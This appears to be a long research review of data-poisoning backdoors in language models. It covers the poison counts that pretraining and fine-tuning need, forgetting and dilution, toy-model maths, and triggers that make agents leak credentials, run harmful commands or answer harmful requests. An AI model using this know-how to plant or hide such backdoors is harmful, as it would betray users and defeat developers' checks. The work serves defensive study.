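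Clean training changes parameters that the backdoor also uses, which can damage it by accident. But these changes come from thousands of unrelated topics and don't consistently work against the backdoor, so they will partly cancel out. Doubling the clean text therefore adds some noise but doesn't double the resistance to the backdoor. This is an inference from how the models train, since nobody has measured these opposing changes directly in the pretraining runs. It is consistent with the checkpoint experiment, where four times as much earlier clean text gave no visible protection.

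The argument also explains why clean data can make a backdoor more precise. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made entirely of poison, the model sometimes switched to German for strings that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data soon corrected most of these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Ordinary text trains the model not to switch languages in general, but it doesn't train the model to ignore the exact trigger.

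In fine-tuning, too, the count can matter more than the percentage. In *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoor for tool use never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

### What a mathematical toy model adds

Seddik and Seddik (2026) give a more formal account in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a trigger direction, and mislabels them. Seddik and Seddik ask how large α, the strength of the trigger, must be when poisoned points are rare.

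The trigger strength α needed at a given poisoned fraction π depends on whether the neuron can learn a new feature. A purely linear neuron can only tilt its decision boundary. The poison tilts it in proportion to πα, and the push on a triggered input is proportional to that tilt times α, or πα². To keep the push constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2). A neuron with an added squared term can build a trigger detector. The detector's strength grows as πα², and its response to a triggered input adds another factor of α², for a total of πα⁴, so α needs to grow only as π^(−1/4).

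If poison becomes 100 times rarer, the linear neuron needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the neuron that learns a feature needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on clean data hardly changes for either. Seddik and Seddik confirmed both scaling rates on synthetic data and on data modelled on three standard image datasets.

They present the result as a mechanism for the near-constant counts in language models, but it explains only part of the pattern. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger in every corpus, which corresponds to a fixed α in the toy model. With α fixed, πα⁴ stays constant only if π does, so the attacker still needs a fixed fraction of the data. This is because the clean points in the toy model also vary along the trigger direction, and training on each one pushes the neuron somewhat against reacting strongly to that direction. A string that never appears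 in clean text is closer to a trigger with a very large α, for which a tiny fraction of poison is enough. The toy model shows why learning a dedicated detector lets a much smaller fraction of poison work, but the near-constant counts also depend on the trigger being absent from clean text.

### When more clean data should raise the count

The simplest exception is a trigger that people already use. Suppose a string occurs in one clean document in a million, and each document is 1,000 tokens long. A corpus of 12 billion tokens would have 12 clean documents containing the string, so 250 poisoned documents would make up 95% of the documents that contain it. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, there would be 260 such clean documents, and the poisoned share would fall to 49%. The poisoning rate therefore matters for this kind of trigger, because the attacker would have to add poisoned documents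 in proportion to the corpus to keep that share up.

Forgetting is a more general problem for the attacker. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. In one run, they trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five poisoned batches and then completed its normal schedule on clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, the drop between 10 and 100 clean steps is about as large as the drop between 100 and 1,000.

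Backdoors that started out equally strong faded at different speeds. The backdoor from one mixture of clean and poisoned data weakened faster at first than the backdoor from another, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind produces the longest-lasting backdoor.

Dilution can strongly affect ordinary memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, with up to 256 copies of each. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus remembered the text less well. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues conclude that how well a model memorises a text depends on the text's frequency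 relative to the size of the corpus, whereas for simple backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage.

The difference probably comes from what the model has to retain. A biography contains many separate details, such as a birthday, and its wording resembles that of countless other biographies with different details, so clean text competes with it directly. The 250 poisoned documents all taught one crude rule, which was to produce gibberish after a string with no competing uses. The gibberish was different in each document, so the model had nothing specific to memorise. No experiment has compared the two kinds of learning in the same training run. A backdoor with a more detailed target may behave more like a biography.

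Training settings affect forgetting too. Most developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. If η is the learning rate at a step and λ the decay setting, each step multiplies the effect of all earlier updates by 1 − ηλ. After many steps, an old update has shrunk by a factor of about

exp(−λ × the sum of later learning rates).

With λ at 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.00015, an update shrinks to 37% of its original size after about 67,000 steps. This would hardly matter in a short run, but a model trained for several hundred thousand steps would lose most of what it learned only at the start. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) proposes that models forget individual examples at least this fast. On that basis, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from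 Meta, has probably forgotten the first 10%.

Even so, weight decay alone would not mean that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus. If a model retained everything from the last 60% of training and nothing from before, an attacker whose documents are spread evenly would need about 1.7 times as many. The count would grow in proportion to the corpus only if the model retained what it learned over a fixed number of recent steps, however long the run. Actual forgetting could be faster than weight decay implies, in which case the attacker would need more than 1.7 times as many.

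The learning rate also affects how much each poisoned document changes the model. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. Developers often lower the rate over the course of pretraining and use lower rates for larger models, so a poisoned document may have less effect if it appears late in training or if the model is very large.

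### Damage without a trigger depends on the rate

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text. Clean documents counteract this damage because they directly teach the skills that the poison harms, whereas they seldom contain a backdoor's rare trigger. More clean text therefore makes the model more resistant to this kind of attack, so the poisoning rate is the natural measure.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured this kind of damage in OLMo-style models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by either gibberish or a change of language, much as in the backdoor experiments. But the researchers tested the models on clean text and ignored whether the trigger worked. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design at the same point in training, and defined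 the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity, so an increase from 20 to 21 is a Δ of 5%.

If ε is the poisoning rate, the damage approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*.

The constant *C* sets the overall amount of damage, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly the damage grows with the rate. Doubling the rate doubles the damage if *a* is 1 and quadruples it if *a* is 2.

A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. Imagine a model with a single parameter θ, whose error on clean text is lowest at θ₀. Near that point the error curve looks like the bottom of a bowl, with height ½*h*(θ − θ₀)², where *h* measures how steeply the sides curve. Let *g* be the slope of the poison's error curve at θ₀. For small ε, training on the mixture settles where the two slopes balance:

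*h*(θ − θ₀) + ε*g* ≈ 0, so θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε*g*/*h*.

The parameter moves by an amount proportional to ε. The bottom of the bowl is flat, though, so a small move costs very little. Putting the shift back into the clean error gives

extra error ≈ ε²*g*²/(2*h*).

Halder and colleagues prove the general version for any number of parameters. If the error functions are smooth and the clean model sits at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, the damage can contain only whole-number powers of ε, and the leading power is normally ε².

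The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training, so at least one assumption must fail in real models. One obvious possibility is that training stops before the model reaches the bottom of the bowl. On a slope, a small push changes the error in direct proportion, which gives an exponent of 1, but that still doesn't produce a true fractional power such as 1.4.

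The proposed explanation is that a language model has a very large number of directions in which the error curve is almost flat. A model learns slowly along such directions, and a run of length *T* leaves many of them unfinished. A longer run reduces the error left by unfinished learning, roughly as *T*^(−β). It also gives the poison more time to push the model along the flat directions, where there is little to hold it back, and this influence grows as ε*T*^γ. The two effects are equally large when *T* is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Near that point, the damage follows a power law with exponent

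*a* = 2β / (β + γ).

For example, β = 2 and γ = 1 give an exponent of 4/3, so doubling the poisoning rate would multiply the damage by about 2.5. As β grows without limit, the unfinished learning disappears faster and the exponent approaches 2 again.

This explanation is less certain than the proof that smooth models give whole-number powers. Halder and colleagues assume that their training runs were about as long as the balance point requires, and they checked for the flat directions in only one small model. A fitted exponent is also weak evidence for a true fractional power, because over a narrow range of rates the sum of a linear and a quadratic term looks much like a single power between 1 and 2. The fitted exponent would then change with the relative size of the two terms.

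General damage and backdoors respond differently to a larger corpus, whatever the exact exponent *a*. If 250 poisoned documents are in a corpus of 260 billion tokens instead of 12 billion, the poisoning rate is lower by a factor of about 22. Under the power law, with everything else equal, general damage would fall by the same factor if *a* is 1 and by about 470 if *a* is 2, but the denial-of-service trigger would still work. Tests of general quality are therefore an especially poor way to find a backdoor in a large model. The power law was fitted at much higher poisoning rates than those in attack experiments, so the size of the fall at such low rates is a guess.

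### How far the 250-document result extends

Souly and colleagues tested only two backdoor objectives in pretraining, both easy to measure in a base model. They would have preferred to test a jailbreak, but they would have needed to safety-train every model first to tell whether the trigger made a difference.

They did not put the denial-of-service models through realistic post-training, so their result shows that 250 documents can plant that backdoor but is little evidence of how many it would need to survive such training. They did run a small simulated alignment test on models with the language-switching backdoor, which nearly removed it from Pythia. Zhang and colleagues' denial-of-service backdoor survived SFT and DPO, but the smallest amount of poison that clearly worked for them was one million tokens, more than twice the amount in the 250 documents.

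The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers now train models of that size on trillions of tokens, which gives the model more time to forget a backdoor and makes even a rare string more likely to appear in clean text. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models.

Hu and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were not enough for a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command. They tested models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each trained on its own Chinchilla-sized corpus and then given clean post-training. In all five runs, the finished agent never ran the command, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Each setting had only one run. The agents were also tested only after post-training had begun, so they may never have learned the behaviour, or may have learned it and then lost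 it. The number of poisoned documents needed can stay nearly constant as the corpus grows and still be much higher for one objective than for another.

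## Why harmful answers may teach a trigger so little during pretraining

Before safety training, a model will often continue a harmful question with a harmful answer, so it is hard to tell whether a jailbreak backdoor works. Souly and colleagues left the jailbreak out of their pretraining runs for that reason. This tendency could also make the backdoor harder to learn, because the trigger adds little help in predicting text that the model already expects.

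A target behaviour is *ordinary* if the model would often show it in the same context without the trigger, and *out of place* if it almost never would. Gibberish and a sudden change to German are out of place at any stage of training. A harmful answer is ordinary in many base models but out of place in a safety-trained assistant. Souly and colleagues sort attacks in a similar way, and they group context extraction and belief manipulation with gibberish. Those three attacks worked for Zhang and colleagues, while their fourth, which had an ordinary target, failed. Four attacks are too few to establish a rule, especially as belief manipulation has no trigger, but the results fit this distinction closely enough to make it worth examining.

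### What a trigger adds to a prediction

Let *x* be the text before the trigger, *t* the trigger and *y* the poisoned continuation. The benefit of learning the trigger is the log-likelihood gain:

gain = average of [log *p*(*y*|*x*,*t*) − log *p*(*y*|*x*)].

Pretraining adjusts the model to maximize log *p* of the training text, so a larger gain means a stronger push to use the trigger. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a gain of 0.69 nats means the trigger makes *y* twice as likely. The calculations below are inferences from published set-ups, and nobody has reported measuring this gain in a poisoning experiment.

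Gibberish is the easiest case. Souly and colleagues drew theirs at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Even a model that has learned the trigger perfectly cannot guess which token comes next, so it can do no better than give every token the same probability. Its loss is then ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats per token. A clean model does worse. If *V* is the vocabulary size, *U* the uniform distribution and *p* the clean model's prediction, its average loss is

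ln *V* + *D*(*U*‖*p*), where *D*(*U*‖*p*) = (1/*V*) Σ ln[(1/*V*) / *p*(*v*)].

The sum runs over every token *v*. The divergence *D* is the gain per token, and it is zero only for a model that already treats all tokens as equally likely. Trained models treat some tokens as more likely than others. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found a built-in bias towards common words in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, and in Pythia it appeared within the first few thousand training steps.

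To estimate the gain roughly, suppose a clean model gives 99% of its probability to 20,000 common tokens and spreads the last 1% over the other 180,000. Its average loss on a random token is 16.0 nats, compared with 12.2 for a model that gives all 200,000 tokens equal probability. The gain is therefore 3.8 nats per token, or about 2,500 nats over 650 tokens of gibberish.

That total overstates the trigger's contribution. After a few dozen random tokens, a competent model will predict more of them whether or not it saw a trigger. Similarly, a model that has written a few German words will continue in German. In context extraction, a clean model seldom begins its reply by repeating the prompt, but after the first few copied words it can easily continue because it has already learned to copy text. For all of these objectives, the trigger helps mainly at the point where the text switches to random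 tokens, German or a copy of the prompt.

### Rare behaviour makes a trigger informative

A limit on the gain follows from how often the behaviour occurs anyway. Suppose it follows *x* with probability *h* when there is no trigger. Let *T*(*y*) be the probability of *y* among texts that show the behaviour, and *O*(*y*) its probability among all other texts. A model that ignores the trigger can at best predict the mixture *hT*(*y*) + (1 − *h*)*O*(*y*), while a model that uses it can predict *T*(*y*). The gain is therefore

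average of ln[ *T*(*y*) / (*hT*(*y*) + (1 − *h*)*O*(*y*)) ] ≤ ln(1/*h*).

It comes close to the limit when *y* could hardly be mistaken for anything else. The limit applies to the whole continuation, whatever its length. A harmful answer may contain many words the model didn't expect, but most of them are just as unexpected with the trigger as without it.

Gibberish could start anywhere, so *h* is tiny. With 250 poisoned documents in 12 billion tokens, gibberish starts on average once every 48 million tokens, so the trigger can provide a gain of at most 17.7 nats per document. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the limit is 20.8 nats. More clean text makes this trigger slightly more informative, if anything.

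Tests on base models give a rough idea of *h* for harmful answers. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts harmfully, compared with 11% for a model pretrained for safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used the same kind of test and found rates of 9.9% for its baseline and 1.0% for its safest model.

| Behaviour | Chance without the trigger | Largest gain per document |
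|---|---|---|
| Gibberish starting at a given token | 1 in 48 million | 17.7 nats |
| Reply that repeats the prompt (assumed rate) | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| Harmful answer, safest model in *Beyond Safe Data* | 1.0% | 4.6 nats |
| Harmful answer, baseline in *Beyond Safe Data* | 9.9% | 2.3 nats |
| Harmful answer, standard model in *Safety Pretraining* | 44% | 0.8 nats |

The spread in the last three rows is large, and *h* can vary just as much within one model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on a set with 200 unsafe prompts. The model answered harmfully 42.4% of the time when its reply started with one particular word, and 0.2% of the time when line breaks came before the same word. So a base model does not always answer harmful questions harmfully, and whether it complies can depend on a trivial feature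 of the text, which is what a jailbreak backdoor requires.

This explanation implies, counterintuitively, that a jailbreak trigger should be easier to plant in a base model trained on safer data. Harmful answers are rarer in that data, so the trigger would help the model more in predicting them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and safer data might hinder the backdoor in other ways.

### Image classifiers ignore a redundant trigger

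The closest precedent comes from image recognition. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) wanted to plant a backdoor without mislabelling any pictures, since a person checking the data might notice a frog labelled as a bird. They first added the trigger only to pictures that already belonged to the target class. Even at 25% poisoning, this attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. The network could recognise a bird from its shape, so it learned only a weak link between the trigger and the label "bird".

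Turner and colleagues then altered the pictures slightly to make them harder to recognise but kept the correct labels, and the attack now succeeded. This is better evidence than a comparison of different objectives, because the label stayed the same and only the usefulness of the ordinary content changed. It is still limited evidence about language models, because a classifier chooses one label from a short list, while a jailbroken model has to write a whole answer.

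In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing one of 12 keywords. If the model had given the keyword a probability below about 0.001 in its context before training, learning the text noticeably changed later outputs. If the keyword was more predictable, the effect was small. But the change also spread to unrelated contexts. For example, a model that had learned an invented link between vermilion and joy began to describe polluted water as vermilion. The study therefore shows that surprising text changes a model more, but it doesn't show that the change stays tied to a trigger.

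### A small gain cannot be the whole explanation

Zhang and colleagues used so much poisoned data that the small gains from each document add up to a large total. At 0.8 nats for each of the 60,000 documents estimated earlier, the total is about 49,000 nats, compared with at most about 4,400 for the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. Total gain is only a rough measure of learning, but by this measure the jailbreak backdoor should have been easier to plant.

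The calculation changes if the poison made harmful answers more likely even without the trigger. In the poisoned conversations, a harmful question always came with both the trigger and a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues describe no conversations in which the same kind of question appears without the trigger and gets a refusal. If the clean corpus contained few such exchanges, the model could learn to give harmful answers to harmful questions in any chat and ignore the trigger. The chance *h* would then rise towards 1 as training went on. If *h* reached 93%, the total gain from 60,000 documents would fall to about the gain from the 250 gibberish documents.

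If this is what happened, adding more documents of the same kind would not help, because each one would also make the trigger more redundant. The attack would need different documents, so it would be wrong to describe the result as "jailbreaks need more samples".

Gibberish and prompt-copying don't have this problem because clean text already provides the contrast. Millions of ordinary documents continue sensibly without the trigger, and people rarely answer a question by repeating it. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues could plant both behaviors without paired examples.

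### The trigger changed the output anyway

The obvious objection is that the trigger often made the jailbreak models' replies incoherent, which a very weak link would not do. Clean models given the same trigger behaved quite differently, so the string alone did not cause the incoherence.

Perhaps the models learned to associate the trigger with the poisoned documents in general rather than with compliance. Those documents had a recognisable style and used chat formats that are rare in web text. Zhang and colleagues found that their poisoned base models could reproduce these formats perfectly. If so, the trigger would make a model imitate the style and format of the poisoned documents without making it more likely to comply, and its replies would be strange but no more harmful than before.

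Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. This accounts for the broken text more directly. But models with such short training could still write some kinds of coherent text, since a separate model of the same size, poisoned for belief manipulation, produced fluent arguments for its position.

Noisy poisoned data could have had a similar effect. The harmful questions and answers came from HH-RLHF, which was also the source of the later safety training data. Zhang and colleagues filtered unsafe replies out of the safety data, but they don't describe checking whether the poisoned answers were clear and compliant. In the training example they print, the answer hedges before complying and then rambles. The base model's printed reply to a different request also hedges, begins to comply and then loses coherence, so the model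 may have been imitating its training data fairly well.

A large gain doesn't guarantee success either. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command that clean agents never produced in their tests, so the target was about as out of place as possible. They compared demonstration documents with *declaration documents*, which state the rule in ordinary prose. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% and with a rare trigger, demonstrations never passed a 32-try success rate of 1% at any model size or stage. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, they reached 0.0%, against 10.5% for declarations. Hu and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations did teach the backdoor but clean post-training overwrote it. Either way, success depends on the form of the document as well as on how surprising the target text is, and Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations.

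### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A fair test would compare two objectives, one ordinary and one out of place, using the same questions, trigger, document length and number of documents. Researchers would train models on the poisoned documents for each objective, with and without partner documents. Each partner would contain the same question as a poisoned document, but without the trigger and with a normal reply, which for the jailbreak would be a refusal. Researchers would then plot a dose-response curve for each of the four cases. They would also need models trained on the partner documents alone, because extra refusals could change how a model responds to harmful questions even without any poison.

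The explanations predict different curves:

| Explanation | Adding paired refusals | Using a more capable model | Using clearer harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is redundant | Large improvement | Little change | Little change |
| The model is too weak | Little change | Large improvement | Some improvement |
| The poison is noisy | Little change | Little change | Large improvement |

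More than one of these explanations could be true, so the experiment would also have to test the changes together. A weak model might need both paired refusals to learn the trigger and better training to act on it.

The researchers should measure the result before post-training as well as after it, since safety training might erase a backdoor that had formed. Counting harmful replies won't work in a base model, for the reason Souly and colleagues give. Likelihoods would. For each held-out question, one can compare a prepared harmful answer *y*ₕ with a prepared refusal *y*ᵣ and calculate

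shift = [log *p*(*y*ₕ|*x*,*t*) − log *p*(*y*ᵣ|*x*,*t*)] − [log *p*(*y*ₕ|*x*) − log *p*(*y*ᵣ|*x*)].

A positive shift means that the trigger moves the model towards compliance, even if the model would write nonsense when generating text freely. An unfamiliar string of the same length would serve as a control. Zhang and colleagues used a similar likelihood test for belief manipulation, and the pretrained checkpoints they planned to release would be enough to run it on their jailbreak, with no new training. A clear positive shift would suggest that the models were weak or the poison was poor, while a shift near zero would suggest that the trigger was redundant.

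The full experiment would be expensive but feasible. It would take 60 training runs, plus controls, to cover two objectives, five doses, two kinds of poisoned data and three random seeds. For comparison, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models.

### The nearest results so far

No published study appears to have run this comparison in pretraining. Two fine-tuning studies from 2026 cover parts of it.

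*SilentCall* varied the numbers of poisoned and benign conversations separately in 161 runs. The target behaviour was an unauthorised tool call, which is out of place. In runs where the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor misfired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. Where the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Contrast with benign conversations therefore helped to keep the behaviour tied to its trigger. Adding more benign conversations did not lower the minimum of 750 poisoned examples, but every run had at least 795 benign conversations, so *SilentCall* did not test training without contrast.

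Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, came closer on the choice of objectives. They fine-tuned backdoors into six instruction-tuned models, making about 800 poisoned models. Two of their four objectives used the same collection of harmful requests. In one, the trigger made the model answer the request. In the other, the model acted as a safety classifier, and the trigger made it label the request "safe". The table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each model, with the same model's rate without the trigger in brackets.

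| Model | Answers the harmful request | Labels the request "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% (11%) | 100% (13%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 22% (13%) | 100% (1%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 64% (1%) | 100% (14%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% (23%) | 15% (1%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% (45%) | 70% (0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% (0%) | 96% (8%) |

The two smallest models learned to change a one-word label far more reliably than to write a harmful answer. This fits the idea that weak models struggle with the answer more than with the trigger. But the results show no simple trend once the larger models are included, and the table mixes model families and uses the best trigger for each entry. All six models had also learned to refuse before the poisoning began, so a harmful answer was already unusual for them, and the redundancy problem should have been much smaller than in pretraining.

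Hughes and colleagues included untriggered versions of the requests, with normal replies, in every training mixture. In one set of runs, they also penalized the model for departing from a frozen clean copy of itself on untriggered inputs. With this penalty, the jailbreak's average success rate fell from about 39% to about 9%, while a backdoor for negative sentiment still reached about 68% after they excluded runs in which the model broke down. The jailbreak average includes such runs, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. Pressure to behave normally without the trigger still seems to have weakened the jailbreak more than the change of tone, which suggests that contrast between triggered and untriggered examples can hinder a jailbreak backdoor as well as help it.

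## How complex triggers and actions raise the count

A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger and then produce the target behaviour, and either part can be hard even when the other is easy. For example, a model may struggle to recognise a writing style used as a trigger, or to write a working command as the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested simple triggers and simple actions, and left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Fine-tuning studies suggest that it can, although few of them vary only the trigger or only the action.

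### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) deals with recognising the trigger. Let *V*(*x*) be the attacker's rule, which equals 1 if the input *x* should activate the backdoor and 0 if it should not. The training algorithm doesn't receive the rule itself, only examples that pair triggers with the attacker's response and other inputs with a normal one. If the finished model responds correctly to new inputs, it must have learned the rule from those examples.

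The formal version is a short lemma. Let *S* be the labelled sample, Train(*S*) the model trained on it, and *B* a check that returns 1 if the backdoor fires. Then

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is a classifier for the rule. If the model misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of the other inputs, the classifier's error is

ε₁ × P(trigger) + ε₀ × P(no trigger).

For example, if half of all inputs are triggers and the model misses 4% of them and misfires on 2% of the rest, the error is 3%.

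An attacker therefore can't install a rule with fewer labelled examples than the best possible learner would need to learn it equally well. If no efficient learner can learn the rule, nobody can install it efficiently by poisoning. The lemma assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who edits the model's parameters directly.

Kaneko combines this with a standard result from learning theory. The capacity *d* of a class of rules (its VC dimension) is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. To learn the hardest rule in the class with an error of at most ε, a learner needs on the order of *d*/ε examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

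This bound is very loose for large models, because *d* covers every rule the network could represent. If *d* equaled the parameter count of a 7-billion-parameter model, an error of 5% would require about 140 billion examples. An attacker who wants the model to react to one string needs far fewer.

A smaller class of rules gives a more useful estimate. Suppose the rule is that *k* particular strings must all appear, and each is one of 100,000 candidates. There are then about *H* = 100,000^*k*/*k*! possible rules. A learner that can search for any rule consistent with its examples needs at most

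(ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

of them, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With ε and δ both at 5%, this gives about 290 examples for one string and 2,060 for ten. Gradient training doesn't search through rules in this way, so its actual requirement could be lower or higher, but the calculation shows why each added string should cost something.

At the other extreme, *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) studies backdoors planted with a single poisoned example, with proofs for simple models such as linear classifiers. If that example uses a direction that clean data never use, the linear model treats clean inputs exactly as if it had been trained without the poison. A model's capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many poisoned examples a particular trigger needs.

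### Triggers that need several strings

Kaneko also measured how the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the number of strings in the trigger. The experiment used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to give the same fixed reply only when all *k* chosen strings appeared in the prompt, with *k* running from 1 to 10. Some non-trigger examples contained up to *k* − 1 of the strings.

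For each *k*, Kaneko tried samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples with five random seeds, and recorded the smallest sample that brought the average of the miss rate and the misfire rate down to 5%. The median rose with *k*. Each sample size is roughly three times the previous one, so the experiment can't show whether the number of examples needed rises smoothly with each added string.

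The same experiment gives a rough upper bound on how many examples the attacker needs. A defender who had to get labels by probing the backdoored model could still reconstruct an eight-string rule within 10,000 examples. A defender with correct labels needed about one step fewer, and the attacker never needed more than that. The attacker's median for eight strings was therefore at most about 3,000.

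Much of the extra poisoned data is probably needed to stop the model from firing on prompts that contain only part of the trigger. If the trigger requires ten strings together, a model that reacts to any one of them has a 100% attack success rate, but it also fires on prompts with only some of the strings. Kaneko's measure penalises these misfires. An attacker who doesn't mind them could use much less poisoned data.

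A rule that is easy to state can still take many examples to learn. In another of Kaneko's experiments, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 100 triggers in the training data, the models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 53% to 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With 10,000 triggers, they reached 86% to 94%. When the rule instead depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with 10,000 triggers. The models had memorised most of the training labels but had learned no rule that worked on new lists.

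Triggers based on how a text is written were also harder than a single string. With 10,000 triggers, average accuracy was 86% for a grammatical pattern and 79% for a writing style.

A unique string can also be hard to learn as a trigger, because the model still has to learn to notice it even if it never appears in clean text. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid triggers in web pages read by an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. When 5% of examples were poisoned, a 100-token trigger in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, but one that looked like random configuration data worked only 8.4% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the random trigger worked 59% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues think random triggers are harder to learn because they lack natural linguistic patterns. Web pages also contain many similar-looking identifiers,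 which may make random triggers harder to pick out.

### A hidden tool call

*SilentCall* used a simple trigger and a more complex action. When the date in the agent's instructions fell in a chosen year, the agent was supposed to carry out the user's request and also make a second tool call that leaked the user's credentials. The second call was the same command every time. Each poisoned conversation had a benign copy with an earlier date and no second call.

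In all 161 runs, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, on between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. The 63 successful runs all used at least 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000.

The number of poisoned examples again seems to matter more than their share of the data. Of the 48 runs with 25% to 35% poison, 22 succeeded, although smaller sets with a higher share had failed. But in every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, the poison was also in the minority, so we don't know whether an attack with 500 poisoned examples and only 100 benign ones would have succeeded.

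The threshold isn't sharp either. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had acquired the backdoor.

### How benign examples keep the backdoor conditional

Benign examples had a much clearer effect on misfires. Among the successful runs with 795 benign examples, the median model made the malicious call on 94% of requests *without* the trigger. With 3,181 benign examples, the median was 0.3%.

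A simple model shows why the balance matters. Let *N* be the number of poisoned examples and *B* the number of benign ones. A model that has learned the extra call but ignores the date would make the call with odds of *N* to *B*. If it also uses the date with strength *s*, the log-odds are roughly

- ln(*N*/*B*) + *s* when the trigger is present
- ln(*N*/*B*) − *s* when it is absent.

The researchers had the models choose the most likely output at each step, so in this picture a model makes the call whenever the log-odds are positive. If *N* is no larger than *B*, the model doesn't make the call without the trigger, however weakly it uses the date. With 3,181 poisoned and 795 benign examples, ln(*N*/*B*) is about 1.4, so the model makes the call even without the trigger unless *s* is larger than that.

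This is a simplification, and it doesn't explain the minimum of 750. With nearly equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples, even a weak response to the date should be enough. The models that failed there had probably not yet learned to produce the extra call. So it seems that a model needs a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the action, while the benign ones teach it when not to use it.

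### Other tool-call backdoors needed fewer examples

Other tool-call backdoors have worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an older and larger model, on about 4,000 clean examples of customer-service tasks, plus poisoned ones in which the agent leaked user data. With 40 poisoned examples the attack never worked, with 80 it worked 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. In their web-browsing experiments, the smallest number that had any effect was 225, and with 454 the attack worked 99% of the time.

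With 200 poisoned examples in the customer-service setting, the attack worked 47% of the time on the smallest model, which had 3 billion parameters, and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. SilentCall's model was closer in size to the smallest one.

In the web setting, Boisvert and colleagues also trained the agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking the user's goal. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this worked 69% of the time, while the leak worked more than 90% of the time with ordinary-language triggers. Going to another website takes the agent away from its task, though it isn't obviously a more complex action. The agent can leak data and still finish the task, so leaking conflicts less with the rest of its training. How well an action fits with the model's normal behaviour may therefore matter as much as how complex it is.

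### A length trigger installed with 90 examples

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no special text and fires when the input reaches a certain length in tokens. In the basic version, the model sorts texts into a few classes, and the trigger makes it choose the attacker's class. The average success rate was 91.4% with 90 poisoned examples and close to 100% when about 5% of the examples were poisoned.

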